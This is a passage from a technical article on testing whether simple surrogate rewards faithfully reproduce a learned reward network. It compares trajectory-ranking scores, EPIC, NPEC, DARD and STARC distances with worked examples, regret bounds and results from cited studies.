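Gleave and colleagues show that shaping can change the Episode Return Correlation distance to practically any value when start states vary. Let A and B be any two rewards, and let episodes start in state X with probability w and otherwise in state Y. On an infinite discounted trajectory, shaping with a potential that is c in X and 0 everywhere else subtracts c from the return if the episode started in X and changes nothing if it started in Y.

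Apply this shaping to both rewards. As c grows, the variance of each set of returns and the covariance between them are all dominated by the same term, c²w(1 − w). The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so it approaches 1, however different A and B are. Now shape A with the potential and B with its negative. The variances grow as before but the covariance approaches −c²w(1 − w), and the correlation approaches −1. Intermediate values of c give correlations in between. (The argument as published uses a single potential for both rewards, which can only push the correlation towards 1. Reaching −1 takes opposite potentials.)

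In the three-state example, if two-step trajectories can start in any of the three states, there are 27 of them. The correlation between F and N then falls from 0.88 to 0.38, while the correlation between T and N rises from −0.52 to 0.71. T copies the −Φ(s) half of the shaping, and most of the variation in N's returns now comes from the potential of the start state. By this score, T, which has the maximum regret, looks much better than F, which has none.

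Gleave and colleagues found the same failure in PointMass, a task in which an agent on a line tries to reach the origin. The distance between a sparse reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0 but was 0.56, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.37. The simplest fix is to calculate the correlation separately for each start state. For tau-b, a tester can drop every pair whose trajectories start in different states.

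### Errors that cancel and pairs that are too easy

Two rewards can rank trajectories identically while disagreeing on most transitions, because errors on different steps can cancel in the total. Suppose a network gives a robot 0 for picking up a box and 2 for delivering it, while a surrogate gives 1 for each. If the robot delivers every box it picks up in the test trajectories, the undiscounted returns match and the surrogate gets a perfect score. But an agent trained on the surrogate could repeatedly pick up and drop the same box, collecting 1 for each pick-up. Measuring errors on single transitions would reveal the flaw, as would comparing shorter segments that end between the pick-up and the delivery.

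Random errors partly cancel too. If the errors on different steps are independent, their total grows with the square root of the trajectory's length, while the difference in return between a good policy and a bad one tends to grow in proportion to length. Longer trajectories are therefore easier to rank correctly.

A high score can also come from a test set with many obvious comparisons. If the set has 50 trajectories from a skilled policy and 50 from a random one, 2,500 of its 4,950 pairs have one trajectory from each policy. A surrogate that gets all of those pairs right but orders the trajectories within each group at random will get about 75% of all pairs right, for a tau-b of about 0.5. Its tau-b within each group would be near zero.

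### Tests with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether their coefficient helps people choose reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked with a small grid world where an agent has to avoid hunger but cannot eat while thirsty. They saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, which was presented as a domain expert's but was produced from the task's evaluation metric. They then repeatedly chose between two reward functions.

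Participants picked the reward function that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. Average workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with both. The differences in time taken were not statistically significant.

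Most of the choices had a clear right answer. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger per 200-step episode, compared with 30 to 52 for the better one. The trajectories were also easy to separate, because they came in equal numbers from low-, medium- and high-scoring groups, and 48 of the 66 pairs contained trajectories from different groups. A reward that ranked the groups correctly and guessed within them would average about 0.73.

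The researchers also checked how well small samples of trajectories reproduce the scores obtained with 1,200. Across 54 reward functions, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.83 for samples of 12, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. Twelve is a reasonable number to ask a person to rank, but a reward network can score thousands, so there is no reason to limit a fidelity test to 12, especially when comparing two surrogates of similar quality.

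*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), gave eleven practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, using preferences from one of the researchers. All of them could see the returns of the trajectories being compared, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The two studies are evidence that practitioners can use the coefficient, but not that it measures fidelity well, because neither involved a surrogate for a network.

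### Training on the coefficient

The follow-up also turned the coefficient into a training loss. Counting correctly ordered pairs gives no gradient to follow, so the researchers replaced the count with a smooth function:

loss = 1 − average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories under the reward being trained, y is 1 if the labeller preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the function switches from −1 to 1. As α grows, the average approaches the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of reversed ones.

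In Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper, rewards trained this way did about as well as rewards trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, or somewhat better, but none of the differences in the main performance measures was statistically significant. The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the preferences favored faster laps. The average fastest lap was 270.7 seconds with the new loss and 277.7 with cross-entropy. The reward trained with the new loss had a weight of 7.0 on progress along the track, compared with only 0.5 for cross-entropy.

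The researchers trace this gap to pairs that the reward model got wrong. Under cross-entropy, a badly misordered pair keeps a large gradient, and a few such pairs cancelled the influence of the others. The tanh function flattens out, so the same pairs have almost no effect. That helps when human labels contain mistakes, but is less useful for fitting a surrogate. A network's own ordering has no labelling noise, so a badly misordered pair is a real failure of the surrogate, and the tanh loss would do little to correct it.

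The paper also proves that, with noise-free labels and in the limit of large α, the loss is lowest for exactly those rewards that order every training pair correctly. Many rewards can meet this condition, and they may behave differently on trajectories outside the training set.

### Ranking scores in recent papers

Several recent papers score reward functions by how they rank trajectories, but compare them with a known reward, an AI judge or a person rather than a reward network. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient as its main measure. In its method, a language model proposes a few reward features, and the weights are learned from preferences between imagined trajectories. The learned reward is then compared with the true reward on 500 real trajectories that share a start state.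 In one insulin-dosing task, a reward learned from a language model's preferences scored 0.85, while rewards that a language model wrote directly from the same description averaged 0.27.

They give two reasons for not judging rewards by the policies those rewards produce. Training policies in these environments takes a lot of computation, and the coefficient covers all the trajectories instead of only those ranked highest. But covering all the trajectories is also a drawback, because an agent seeks out the highest-ranked ones, and P shows how much harm a mistake there can do. They also compute returns without discounting, so the shared start state does not remove the effect of shaping on trajectories that end in different places.

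Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used a tau-a version of the coefficient to discard poor reward functions before training agents on them. Because their segments differed in length, they compared average reward per step, not total reward. Averaging hides a constant offset, which matters if episodes can end early. They also tested whether the coefficient could predict which of two reward functions would train the agent that a vision-language model preferred. It did clearly better than chance only with about 100 or more preferences. Their main experiments collected at most 40, and they concluded that the filter probably contributed little.

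In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) trained a reward so that the ranks of its returns match human ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They used the coefficient as a secondary check and found that their rewards generally agreed better with the environment's reward than competing methods' rewards did.

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) derives "surrogate rewards" from the change in a language model's word probabilities when its prompt states an objective, such as being concise. These surrogates are not small trees or formulas, and the test ranks objectives by how well a given response satisfies them, rather than ranking trajectories. Accuracy against two AI judges was 0.66 to 0.72 for ordering the objectives and 0.76 to 0.83 for picking out the best- and worst-satisfied ones. The gap is another sign that extreme comparisons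 are easier.

### Choosing the trajectories

To test whether a surrogate would produce the same behaviour as the network, a tester should compare trajectories that start in the same state. In a simulator, the tester can reset to a saved state and run several policies from it. The trajectories should also end in the same state or be long enough for the discount γⁿ to be negligible. If episodes can end early, the test should include trajectories of different lengths and compare their total rather than average rewards, so that it can detect a wrong constant offset.

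If the aim is to predict the network's choices between clips, the test pairs should look like the ones the network will have to judge, with the same clip length and the same mix of start and end states. Matching is a mistake here because shaping affects those choices. Length also matters when people provide the labels. Kharyal and colleagues used clips of up to 200 steps for Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, because 50 steps were too few to judge its behaviour, while much longer clips tend to make reward learning harder.

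For either purpose, it helps to group the pairs by the difference between the network's returns and report agreement for each group. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the trajectory with the higher return has a 50% to 62% probability of being preferred when the difference is at most 0.5, and more than 88% when it is above 2. If agreement is high only in the group with the largest differences, the surrogate can separate good trajectories from bad ones but can't reliably rank closer pairs. Mistakes in the group with the smallest differences are common but matter little, because choosing the wrong trajectory loses only that small difference in return.

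The trajectories the surrogate ranks highest need a separate check, because an agent will seek them out. In the nine-trajectory example, F and N rank the same trajectory first, and it has a return of 2.5 under N. P has a three-way tie for first place, and each of the three has a return of only 1.5 under N. F does better than P on this check, even though P has the higher tau-b.

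## Comparing rewards after removing potential shaping

When two trajectories share their start and end states, shaping cannot change which has the higher return. A tester can also remove shaping from the rewards and compare them one transition at a time. Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to do this. EPIC first canonicalises each reward, converting it to a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions, and then measures how strongly the two standard forms correlate.

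Jenner and Gleave point out that EPIC has limited use for judging a learned reward when there is no true reward to compare it with. A fidelity test avoids this problem because the reference is the network, which the tester can query at will.

### Canonicalisation

To canonicalise a reward R, choose one distribution over states and another over actions. Draw two states S and S′ independently from the first and an action A from the second. Then

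C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)],

where E is the average over the random draws. The formula is easier to read with M(s) for E[R(s, A, S′)], the average reward for a move from s to a random state, and m for the average of M over all states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γm.

Shaping with a potential Φ lowers the reward of every move out of s by Φ(s). It therefore lowers M(s) by the same amount, so subtracting M(s) cancels the reduction. Shaping also raises the reward of every move into s′ by γΦ(s′). Because it lowers M(s′) by Φ(s′), adding γM(s′) cancels this increase. The last term removes any constant offset.

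The full proof takes a few lines. Let R′ be R plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and let φ be the average of Φ over the state distribution. Then M′(s) = M(s) + γφ − Φ(s) and m′ = m + γφ − φ. Substituting these into the formula gives

C(R′) − C(R) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[γφ − Φ(s′)] − [γφ − Φ(s)] − γ[γφ − φ] = 0.

The step for m′ requires S and S′ to have the same distribution. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that if they differ, the remainder is γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)]. This remainder is constant, so it does not affect a correlation.

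The terms γM(s′) − M(s) are potential shaping with M as the potential, so C(R) has the same optimal policies as R in a task that never ends.

Like plain correlation, EPIC ignores a constant offset in the reward, but such an offset can change behaviour if episodes can end early. The experiments in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a version of CartPole without early termination, because otherwise any positive reward would lead the agent to balance the pole.

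### The distance and its scale

The second step draws transitions from the coverage distribution and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonicalised rewards. The EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Skalse and colleagues give an equivalent form of the EPIC distance that explains its scale. They divide each canonicalised reward by its root-mean-square size, which makes both rewards points on a sphere of radius 1, and take half the straight-line distance between them. The EPIC distance is therefore 0 for equivalent rewards, which are the same point, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, which are at right angles and √2 apart, and 1 for opposite rewards, which are 2 apart.

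The scale is easy to misread because an unrelated surrogate scores 0.71, where readers might expect 0.5 or 1. The table converts distances back to correlations. Its last column shows the share of the canonicalised network's variance that the surrogate would still miss after the best linear adjustment.

| EPIC distance | ρ | Variance missed, 1 − ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 4% |
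| 0.2 | 0.92 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.71 | 0 | 100% |

The distance is undefined when a canonicalised reward is constant. This happens with a single-leaf tree and with a surrogate that reproduces only the network's shaping.

### The three-state example

Give all three states equal weight in canonicalisation and all nine transitions equal weight in the correlation. N's average rewards for leaving states 1, 2 and 3 are 4/3, −2/3 and −8/3, and the average of these is −2/3. For the move 3→3, therefore,

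C(N) = −1 + ½(−8/3) − (−8/3) − ½(−2/3) = 2/3.

The same calculation for the other moves gives 2/3 for entering state 3 and −1/3 for entering state 1 or 2, wherever the agent comes from. This removes the shaping, so N now looks like the simple rule it was built from.

| Surrogate | Canonicalised reward for entering states 1, 2, 3 | ρ with C(N) | EPIC distance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | −1/3, −1/3, 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
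| T | 1, 0, −1 | −0.87 | 0.97 | 2 |
| P | depends on both states | −0.33 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

EPIC distance ranks the surrogates in the same order as their regrets, whereas R² got that order badly wrong. T's error is visible in its canonicalised values, which reward entering state 1 and penalise entering state 3. EPIC distance also identifies the formula that copied N's shaping but gave −0.1 for entering state 3 as a poor match. Despite its R² of 0.90, that formula has an EPIC distance of 1, the maximum.

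P's distance is large even though eight of its nine values are correct, because most of the variance that P reproduced was shaping. Without shaping, the squared deviations of N add up to 2 instead of 38, so an error of 3 on one transition is large by comparison. Canonicalisation also spreads the error. P's wrong value for 3→3 lowers M(3) by 1, which changes the canonicalised reward of every move into or out of state 3. Gleave and colleagues show that an error of λ on the transition (x, u, x′) changes the correction on other transitions by up to λ(1 + γp(x))p(u)p(x′), where p is the probability of each state or action in the canonicalisation distributions. For P this is 3 × 7/6 × 1/3 = 7/6, with p(u) counted as 1 because the rewards here ignore the action. They recommend broad distributions so that no single transition has much influence.

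EPIC is still an average, so a rare error can have little effect on it. In the 100-state version of the example, P has an R² of 0.9998 and an EPIC distance of 0.15. The EPIC distance is a clearer warning than the R², but the regret is still 2/3.

### Estimating the distance from samples

With many states, the tester can't average over all of them. Gleave and colleagues estimate the distance as follows.

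1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, s′) from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a second batch of state–action pairs (x, u), with x from the state distribution and u from the action distribution.
3. For each transition in the first batch, query the reward on (s′, u, x) for every pair in the second batch. Average the results and multiply by γ.
4. Average the reward on (s, u, x) over the same pairs.
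5. Add the result of step 3 to R(s, a, s′) and subtract the result of step 4. The constant γm can be left out, because correlation ignores it.
6. Do this for both rewards, correlate the two lists of values, and convert ρ to a distance.

If steps 3 and 4 use the same second batch, shaping cancels up to a constant no matter how small the batch is. A small batch only makes the choice of standard form noisier. The network and the surrogate should also use the same batch, or two equivalent rewards will have slightly different standard forms.

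The number of queries grows with the product of the batch sizes. With batches of 32,768, Gleave and colleagues needed about a billion reward queries, which is feasible for a small network but not for a large one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used 1,024 transitions and 128 canonicalisation samples, or fewer than 300,000 queries per reward. Evaluating the surrogate adds almost no computation because it is a small tree or formula.

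### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret in any environment with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. For a network N and a surrogate at distance D, the regret under N of optimising the surrogate is at most

16K‖N‖₂D / (1 − γ),

where ‖N‖₂ is the root mean square of N's outputs over the coverage distribution. K measures how well that distribution covers what good agents do. Take the optimal policy for the network and the optimal policy for the surrogate. At each time step, compare how likely each policy is to make a given transition with how likely the coverage distribution is to draw it. K must be at least as large as the largest of these ratios. In the three-state example, N's optimal policy makes the move 3→3 with certainty from its second step onwards, while the coverage distribution draws it one time in nine,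 so K is 9. In the 100-state version K is 10,000.

The proof resembles the one for the largest pointwise error. After both rewards are canonicalised and scaled to size 1, their average absolute difference is at most 2D. Each transition is at most K times as likely under either optimal policy as under the coverage distribution, so the expected difference at each step is at most 2KD. Summing over steps with discounting bounds the difference in each policy's return by 2KD/(1 − γ). Regret involves two such differences, so it is at most 4KD/(1 − γ). Converting back to N's units multiplies this bound by the size of C(N), which is at most 4‖N‖₂.

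The bound's numerical value is nearly useless. In the example it is 622D, and no policy can have a regret above 2, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.003. The bound is loose partly because K is based on the assumption that the surrogate's error is concentrated on exactly the transitions that the agent repeats, and partly because ‖N‖₂ includes shaping, which does not affect regret or EPIC distance. Replacing N with the equivalent F reduces the bound to 166D.

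A tester can do better by stopping before the proof's last step and using the measured size of C(N). The bound is then 4K‖C(N)‖₂D/(1 − γ), or 34D in the example, which is informative for distances below 0.06. (This step treats the canonicalised rewards as having an average of zero. They do if the coverage distribution draws states, actions and next states independently from the canonicalisation distributions, as it does here.)

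For continuous states, Gleave and colleagues prove a similar bound that assumes both rewards are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the transition changes the reward by at most a proportional amount. Without this assumption, a reward could be badly wrong along the exact path an agent follows and the EPIC distance would not change, because a single path has zero probability under a continuous distribution. A decision tree is not Lipschitz because its output jumps at every threshold, so the bound does not cover ordinary tree surrogates, although it can cover smooth formulas and trees that blend their leaves.

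### Searching for the nearest equivalent reward

A more direct way to ignore shaping and scale is to search all rewards equivalent to the surrogate for the one closest to the network. Gleave and colleagues tested this method, called Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), as an alternative to EPIC. NPEC finds the smallest distance (for example, root-mean-square error) between the network and any positive multiple of the surrogate plus shaping. It then divides this by the smallest distance that shaping alone can achieve, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. The search adjusts only the surrogate, because if it could change both rewards, it could shrink both towards zero and always find a perfect match.

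In the three-state example, with root-mean-square error, NPEC is 0 for F and 1 for both T and P. After shaping is removed, T and P correlate negatively with N, so the best positive scaling factor for either is as close to zero as possible. NPEC therefore can't distinguish an unrelated surrogate from an opposite one. The same problem appeared in a small grid world, where Gleave and colleagues computed both measures exactly. The NPEC distances from one of their rewards to the others all lay between 0.98 and 1, while the EPIC distances ranged from 0.66 to 1.

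NPEC can also depend on which reward is adjusted. In an undiscounted two-state example from the same paper, it is 0.5 when one reward is adjusted and 1 when the other is. For a fidelity test, adjusting the surrogate to fit the network seems the natural choice.

Outside small environments, the search needs gradient descent to fit a scale, an offset and a neural network that represents the potential, and it may not find the best fit. This problem appeared in PointMass, the task where Episode Return Correlation gave a large distance between a sparse reward and a dense, shaped version of it. Gleave and colleagues compared hand-written rewards there, using transitions from a policy that acted at random. The table gives each method's estimate for the sparse and dense pair, along with the time and number of reward queries it needed for 25 comparisons.

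| Method | Sparse to dense (correct: 0) | Time | Reward queries | Widest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | below 0.001 | 6,738 s | 1.07 billion | 0.006 |
| EPIC, 4,096 per batch | not given | 17 s | 17 million | 0.023 |
| NPEC | 0.58 | 29,769 s | 75 million | 0.316 |
| Episode Return Correlation | 0.56 | 1,376 s | 6.6 million | 0.016 |

The paper's main text lists NPEC's running time as 31 hours, but its table of timings lists 29,769 seconds, or about eight hours. By either figure, NPEC is by far the slowest method. Training policies on the rewards instead would have taken about four hours. In two harder tasks with simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the NPEC estimates often exceeded 1, although the true value cannot.

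In Hopper, Episode Return Correlation detected a similarity that EPIC missed. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 for every pairing of a running reward with a backflip reward, while Episode Return Correlation gave lower distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel. Two rewards can be unrelated on single transitions and still favour partly similar trajectories, so a trajectory score is worth reporting along with EPIC.

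### Distance and policy performance

Gleave and colleagues also compared four learned rewards with the true reward in a maze task, measuring the distances on transitions from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Two had distances of 0.03 and 0.06, and policies trained on them earned average returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of policies trained on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.40 and 0.89, and policies trained on them earned average returns of −27 and −31.

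*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found no such relationship. In the methods it covers, a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. The best rewards had an EPIC distance from the environment's own reward of about 0.2 to 0.3 in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, and 0.3 to 0.45 in MuJoCo, a set of simulated movement tasks. Within a task, the rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 in Meta-World and +0.08 in MuJoCo, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

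The two results are compatible. The maze rewards ranged from nearly perfect to nearly opposite, while the language models' rewards were all moderately close to the reference. Also, the benchmark scores measured task success, not return under the reference reward, and many different rewards can teach a robot arm to open a drawer. Neither study compared a surrogate with a network, but they suggest that a surrogate at a distance of 0.05 is probably safer to optimise than one at 0.5, and that a difference between 0.2 and 0.3 may mean little.

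The second study also measured distances for random rewards, which were typically 0.65 in Meta-World and 0.74 in MuJoCo. These are the practical baselines for unrelated rewards in those tasks, compared with a theoretical value of 0.71. A tester can find the baseline for a surrogate by giving its leaves random values and measuring the distance again.

### Surrogates that depend on one state

Many readable surrogates depend on only one of the two states in a transition. If a reward depends only on the next state, M is the same everywhere, and canonicalisation only subtracts the average. The EPIC distance between two such rewards is therefore √((1 − ρ)/2), with ρ computed on the original rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* uses this simplification, and *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses it to score predictions of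 an agent's progress towards a goal.

The shortcut is invalid if the network contains shaping, because shaping depends on both states. In the three-state example, the shortcut would give distances of 0.46 for F, 0.32 for T and 0.21 for P, which is the wrong order.

Canonicalisation turns a surrogate that depends only on the current state into γ(M(s′) − m), a reward for entering the next state. Such a surrogate can't express general shaping because, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out, rewards that differ by shaping must depend on the whole transition. However, it can be equivalent to the network without reproducing the shaping. A tree that gives 2 in state 3 and 0 in the other two states has an EPIC distance of 0 from N. Its R² against N is −1.26 and its plain correlation is −0.69, so anyone relying on either score would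 reject the tree even though it induces exactly the right behaviour.

This tree has the same three leaves as T, so T's splits were adequate, and it failed because its leaf values were chosen by squared error. But a tree that depends on one state cannot reach a distance of 0, whatever its leaf values, if the canonicalised network also depends on the action or on both states, for instance because it penalises effort.

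### Impossible transitions

Canonicalisation pairs states at random, so it queries both rewards on moves that can't happen. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data for a network trained on real movement contains no such transitions, so its output on them is likely to be arbitrary.

In a fidelity test, the network's arbitrary output is still the reference, so the surrogate is penalised for not matching it. Suppose the move 3→1 is impossible in the three-state environment, and a surrogate matches N on the eight possible moves but gives −1 instead of −4 for 3→1. This error cannot change any agent's behaviour, so the regret is 0. But it does change M(3), and therefore the canonicalised rewards of possible moves. Even if the correlation uses only the eight possible moves, the EPIC distance is 0.28.

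Whether that penalty is fair depends on what the surrogate is for. Gleave and colleagues deliberately allow impossible transitions because they may become possible if the environment changes after training. If the environment is fixed, the penalty is irrelevant. Fitting the surrogate on random pairs of states as well would lower the distance, but a small tree would then use some of its few leaves for impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues instead use a model of the environment to choose more realistic pairs.

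### Comparing a third reward

EPIC distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this when the true reward is hard to query. A tester can build a stand-in that is easier to query, measure its distance from the true reward once, and then compare other rewards with the stand-in.

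An auditor can use a surrogate to estimate how far its network is from a written specification of what the network should reward. If the surrogate is 0.05 from the network and 0.10 from the specification, then by the triangle inequality the network is between 0.05 and 0.15 from the specification. The auditor can check further specifications the same way without querying the network again. If the surrogate were 0.30 from the network, the range would be wider, from 0.20 to 0.40. The inequality applies only if all the distances use the same coverage and canonicalisation distributions.

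By the same argument, one surrogate can describe several networks, as long as they are close to each other. Gleave and colleagues propose something similar for interpretability work in general, where studying one reward model closely would give some guarantees about others in the same cluster.

### Fitting a surrogate to the distance

A surrogate that scores badly on EPIC may only need a different fitting objective. Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, used EPIC distance as a loss and believed they were the first to use it in an optimisation objective. Their agent had already learned a large family of skills without any task reward. Each skill had a numerical code and its own learned reward function. For a new task, they searched for the code whose reward had the lowest EPIC distance to the task's reward, either by gradient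 descent or by repeatedly sampling codes and concentrating on the best ones.

On a task where a robot arm pushes a block to a goal, the skill found by sampling scored 80.2 before any further training, compared with 72 to 75 for methods that tried skills out in the environment. More relevant to surrogates is the comparison of losses, in which skills chosen by EPIC distance scored 21.0, compared with 8.7 for absolute error and 7.9 for squared error. Adjusting the scale as well lowered the scores for the two simpler losses to 5.5 and 4.0. The search varied only the skill code and kept the reward network fixed, which is an easier problem than building a tree. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) also uses EPIC during training, adding a penalty based on the distance between rewards to its loss.

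Standard tree-building algorithms can't use EPIC directly. They score each split by the errors on its two sides, but under EPIC the value of one leaf also affects the canonicalised rewards of transitions in other leaves. There are two simple ways around this.

The first is to canonicalise the network and then fit a tree to C(N) by squared error. In the three-state example, a single split on whether the next state is 3 now removes all the variance, and splits on the current state remove none, so the tree learner that previously chose the wrong split would choose the right one. Jenner and Gleave's search for the potential that makes the reward sparsest or smoothest can replace canonicalisation, and its result may suit a small tree better than C(N).

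The second approach keeps an existing tree's splits and refits its leaf values. Canonicalisation is linear, so the canonicalised tree is a sum of its canonicalised leaves, weighted by the leaf values. An ordinary linear regression of C(N) on the canonicalised leaves therefore finds the leaf values that give the highest correlation and so the lowest EPIC distance. For T, the refitted values are 0, 0 and 2, up to a constant, and they reduce the distance from 0.97 to 0.

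A surrogate fitted either way still needs testing on newly drawn transitions. If it is meant to predict the network's choices between clips, it will also need its scale restored and may need the shaping added back.

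## Distances that take the environment's dynamics into account

EPIC ignores the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability that each action leads to each next state. Wulfe and colleagues object that it therefore scores rewards on impossible transitions, as already described. Skalse and colleagues object that its regret bound scales with the size of the reward, not with the range of returns an agent could achieve. Losing 5 is minor if the achievable returns run from 0 to 1,000 but severe if they run from 0 to 6, and the size of the reward does not distinguish these cases. Each group proposed a distance that uses the dynamics.

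### Comparing with realistic moves

Wulfe and colleagues call their method the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It follows the same plan as EPIC but takes its averages over different states. EPIC averages the reward of moves to random states, whereas DARD averages over moves that the environment, or a model of it, would produce:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

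Here A is a random action, S′ is a state that follows s, and S″ is a state that follows s′. As in EPIC, potential shaping cancels, and the second step is to compute the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards.

The last term is a compromise because it pairs S′ with S″, which follows s′ and may not be reachable from S′. For example, the earlier surrogate whose only error is on the impossible move 3→1 has a DARD distance of 0.02 if all available moves are equally likely. This is much lower than its EPIC distance of 0.28, but still not 0.

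Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space full of moving balls to reach a goal. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. The researchers measured how far several reward functions were from the true reward, then trained policies on each one and recorded their return under the true reward. The distances in the table use transitions from random actions.

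| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Same, with noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.64 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.53 | 83.4 |
| Network fitted to shaped reward on real moves | 0.028 | 0.69 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.18 | 82.3 |
| Network fitted to shaped reward on random pairs of states | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
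| Network trained on preferences | 0.11 | 0.70 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.17 | 32.8 |

The two fitted networks are the closest thing in this experiment to a surrogate, because each was trained to imitate another reward function's outputs, though in our case the surrogate would imitate the network. Policies trained on either network performed well, but EPIC gave a large distance only to the network that wasn't trained on impossible moves, which supports the first complaint.

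The Reacher result in the last row is less encouraging. The network trained on preferences produced far worse policies than the fitted network, but its DARD distance was only slightly higher, at 0.064 compared with 0.050. Unlike EPIC, DARD ranked the two networks correctly, but the distances didn't show how much worse the policies would be. The distances also depend heavily on the transitions used. With transitions from an expert policy, they were 0.25 and 0.18.

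DARD does not need a perfect model of the environment. In Bouncing Balls, learned models gave almost the same distances as the hand-built one. But in Reacher with expert transitions, their distances were too low, for example 0.14 instead of 0.18, because the rewards were sensitive to small errors in the predicted states.

Wulfe and colleagues warn against using DARD where neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as in a robot task with short time steps and a smooth reward, because subtracting local averages then leaves little except noise. The formula implies that the problem is worse for trees, because if a transition and its neighbours all fall in one leaf with value r, the transformed reward is r + γr − r − γr = 0. A tree with large leaves will therefore have a transformed reward of 0 almost everywhere, and its score will depend on the few transitions near a threshold.

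DARD also has no regret bound. Skalse and colleagues point out that its last term depends on both s and s′ in a way that potential shaping cannot, so the transformed reward may rank policies differently from the original.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues start from the theorem that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of positive rescaling, potential shaping and redistribution among next states. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but not its expected reward. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the network gives 10 for the first and 0 for the second. A surrogate that gives 5 for both has the same expected reward, so no policy's expected return changes. EPIC counts this difference as an error, which unfairly penalizes a tree that splits only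 on the current state and action.

Their distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, remove all three differences. There is a whole family of them, because each step allows a choice:

1. Canonicalise both rewards with a linear function that removes shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide each result by its size, using any norm, such as the sum of absolute values (L1) or the root of the sum of squares (L2). A result that is zero everywhere stays as it is.
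3. Measure the distance between the two results, using a norm or anything that agrees with a norm up to constant factors.

The most practical canonicalisation is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). Choose any fixed reference policy, such as acting at random. Let W(s) be its expected return from state s under the reward R. Then

VAL(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γW(S′)] − W(s),

where S′ is drawn from the environment's own dynamics. In words, this is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow the reference policy than to follow that policy from the start. Reinforcement learning textbooks call this the advantage of the action.

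Shaping with Φ lowers W(s) by Φ(s), so the shaping terms in the reward cancel against the changes in γW(S′) and W(s). Averaging over S′ removes differences that come from redistributing reward across next states without changing its expected value. The reference policy is only a point of comparison and does not have to be good.

For N in the three-state example, a policy that picks the next state at random has W = 2/3, −4/3 and −10/3 in states 1, 2 and 3. The canonicalised reward of the move 3→3 is −1 + ½(−10/3) + 10/3 = 2/3, the same as under EPIC. The two methods give the same canonicalised rewards when every move is possible and the reference policy picks each with equal probability. With L2 norms and the result halved to fit a scale from 0 to 1, the STARC distances of F, T and P are therefore 0, 0.97 and 0.82, as before. The methods differ once some moves are impossible, and the surrogate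 that misvalues only the impossible move 3→1 has a STARC distance of 0.

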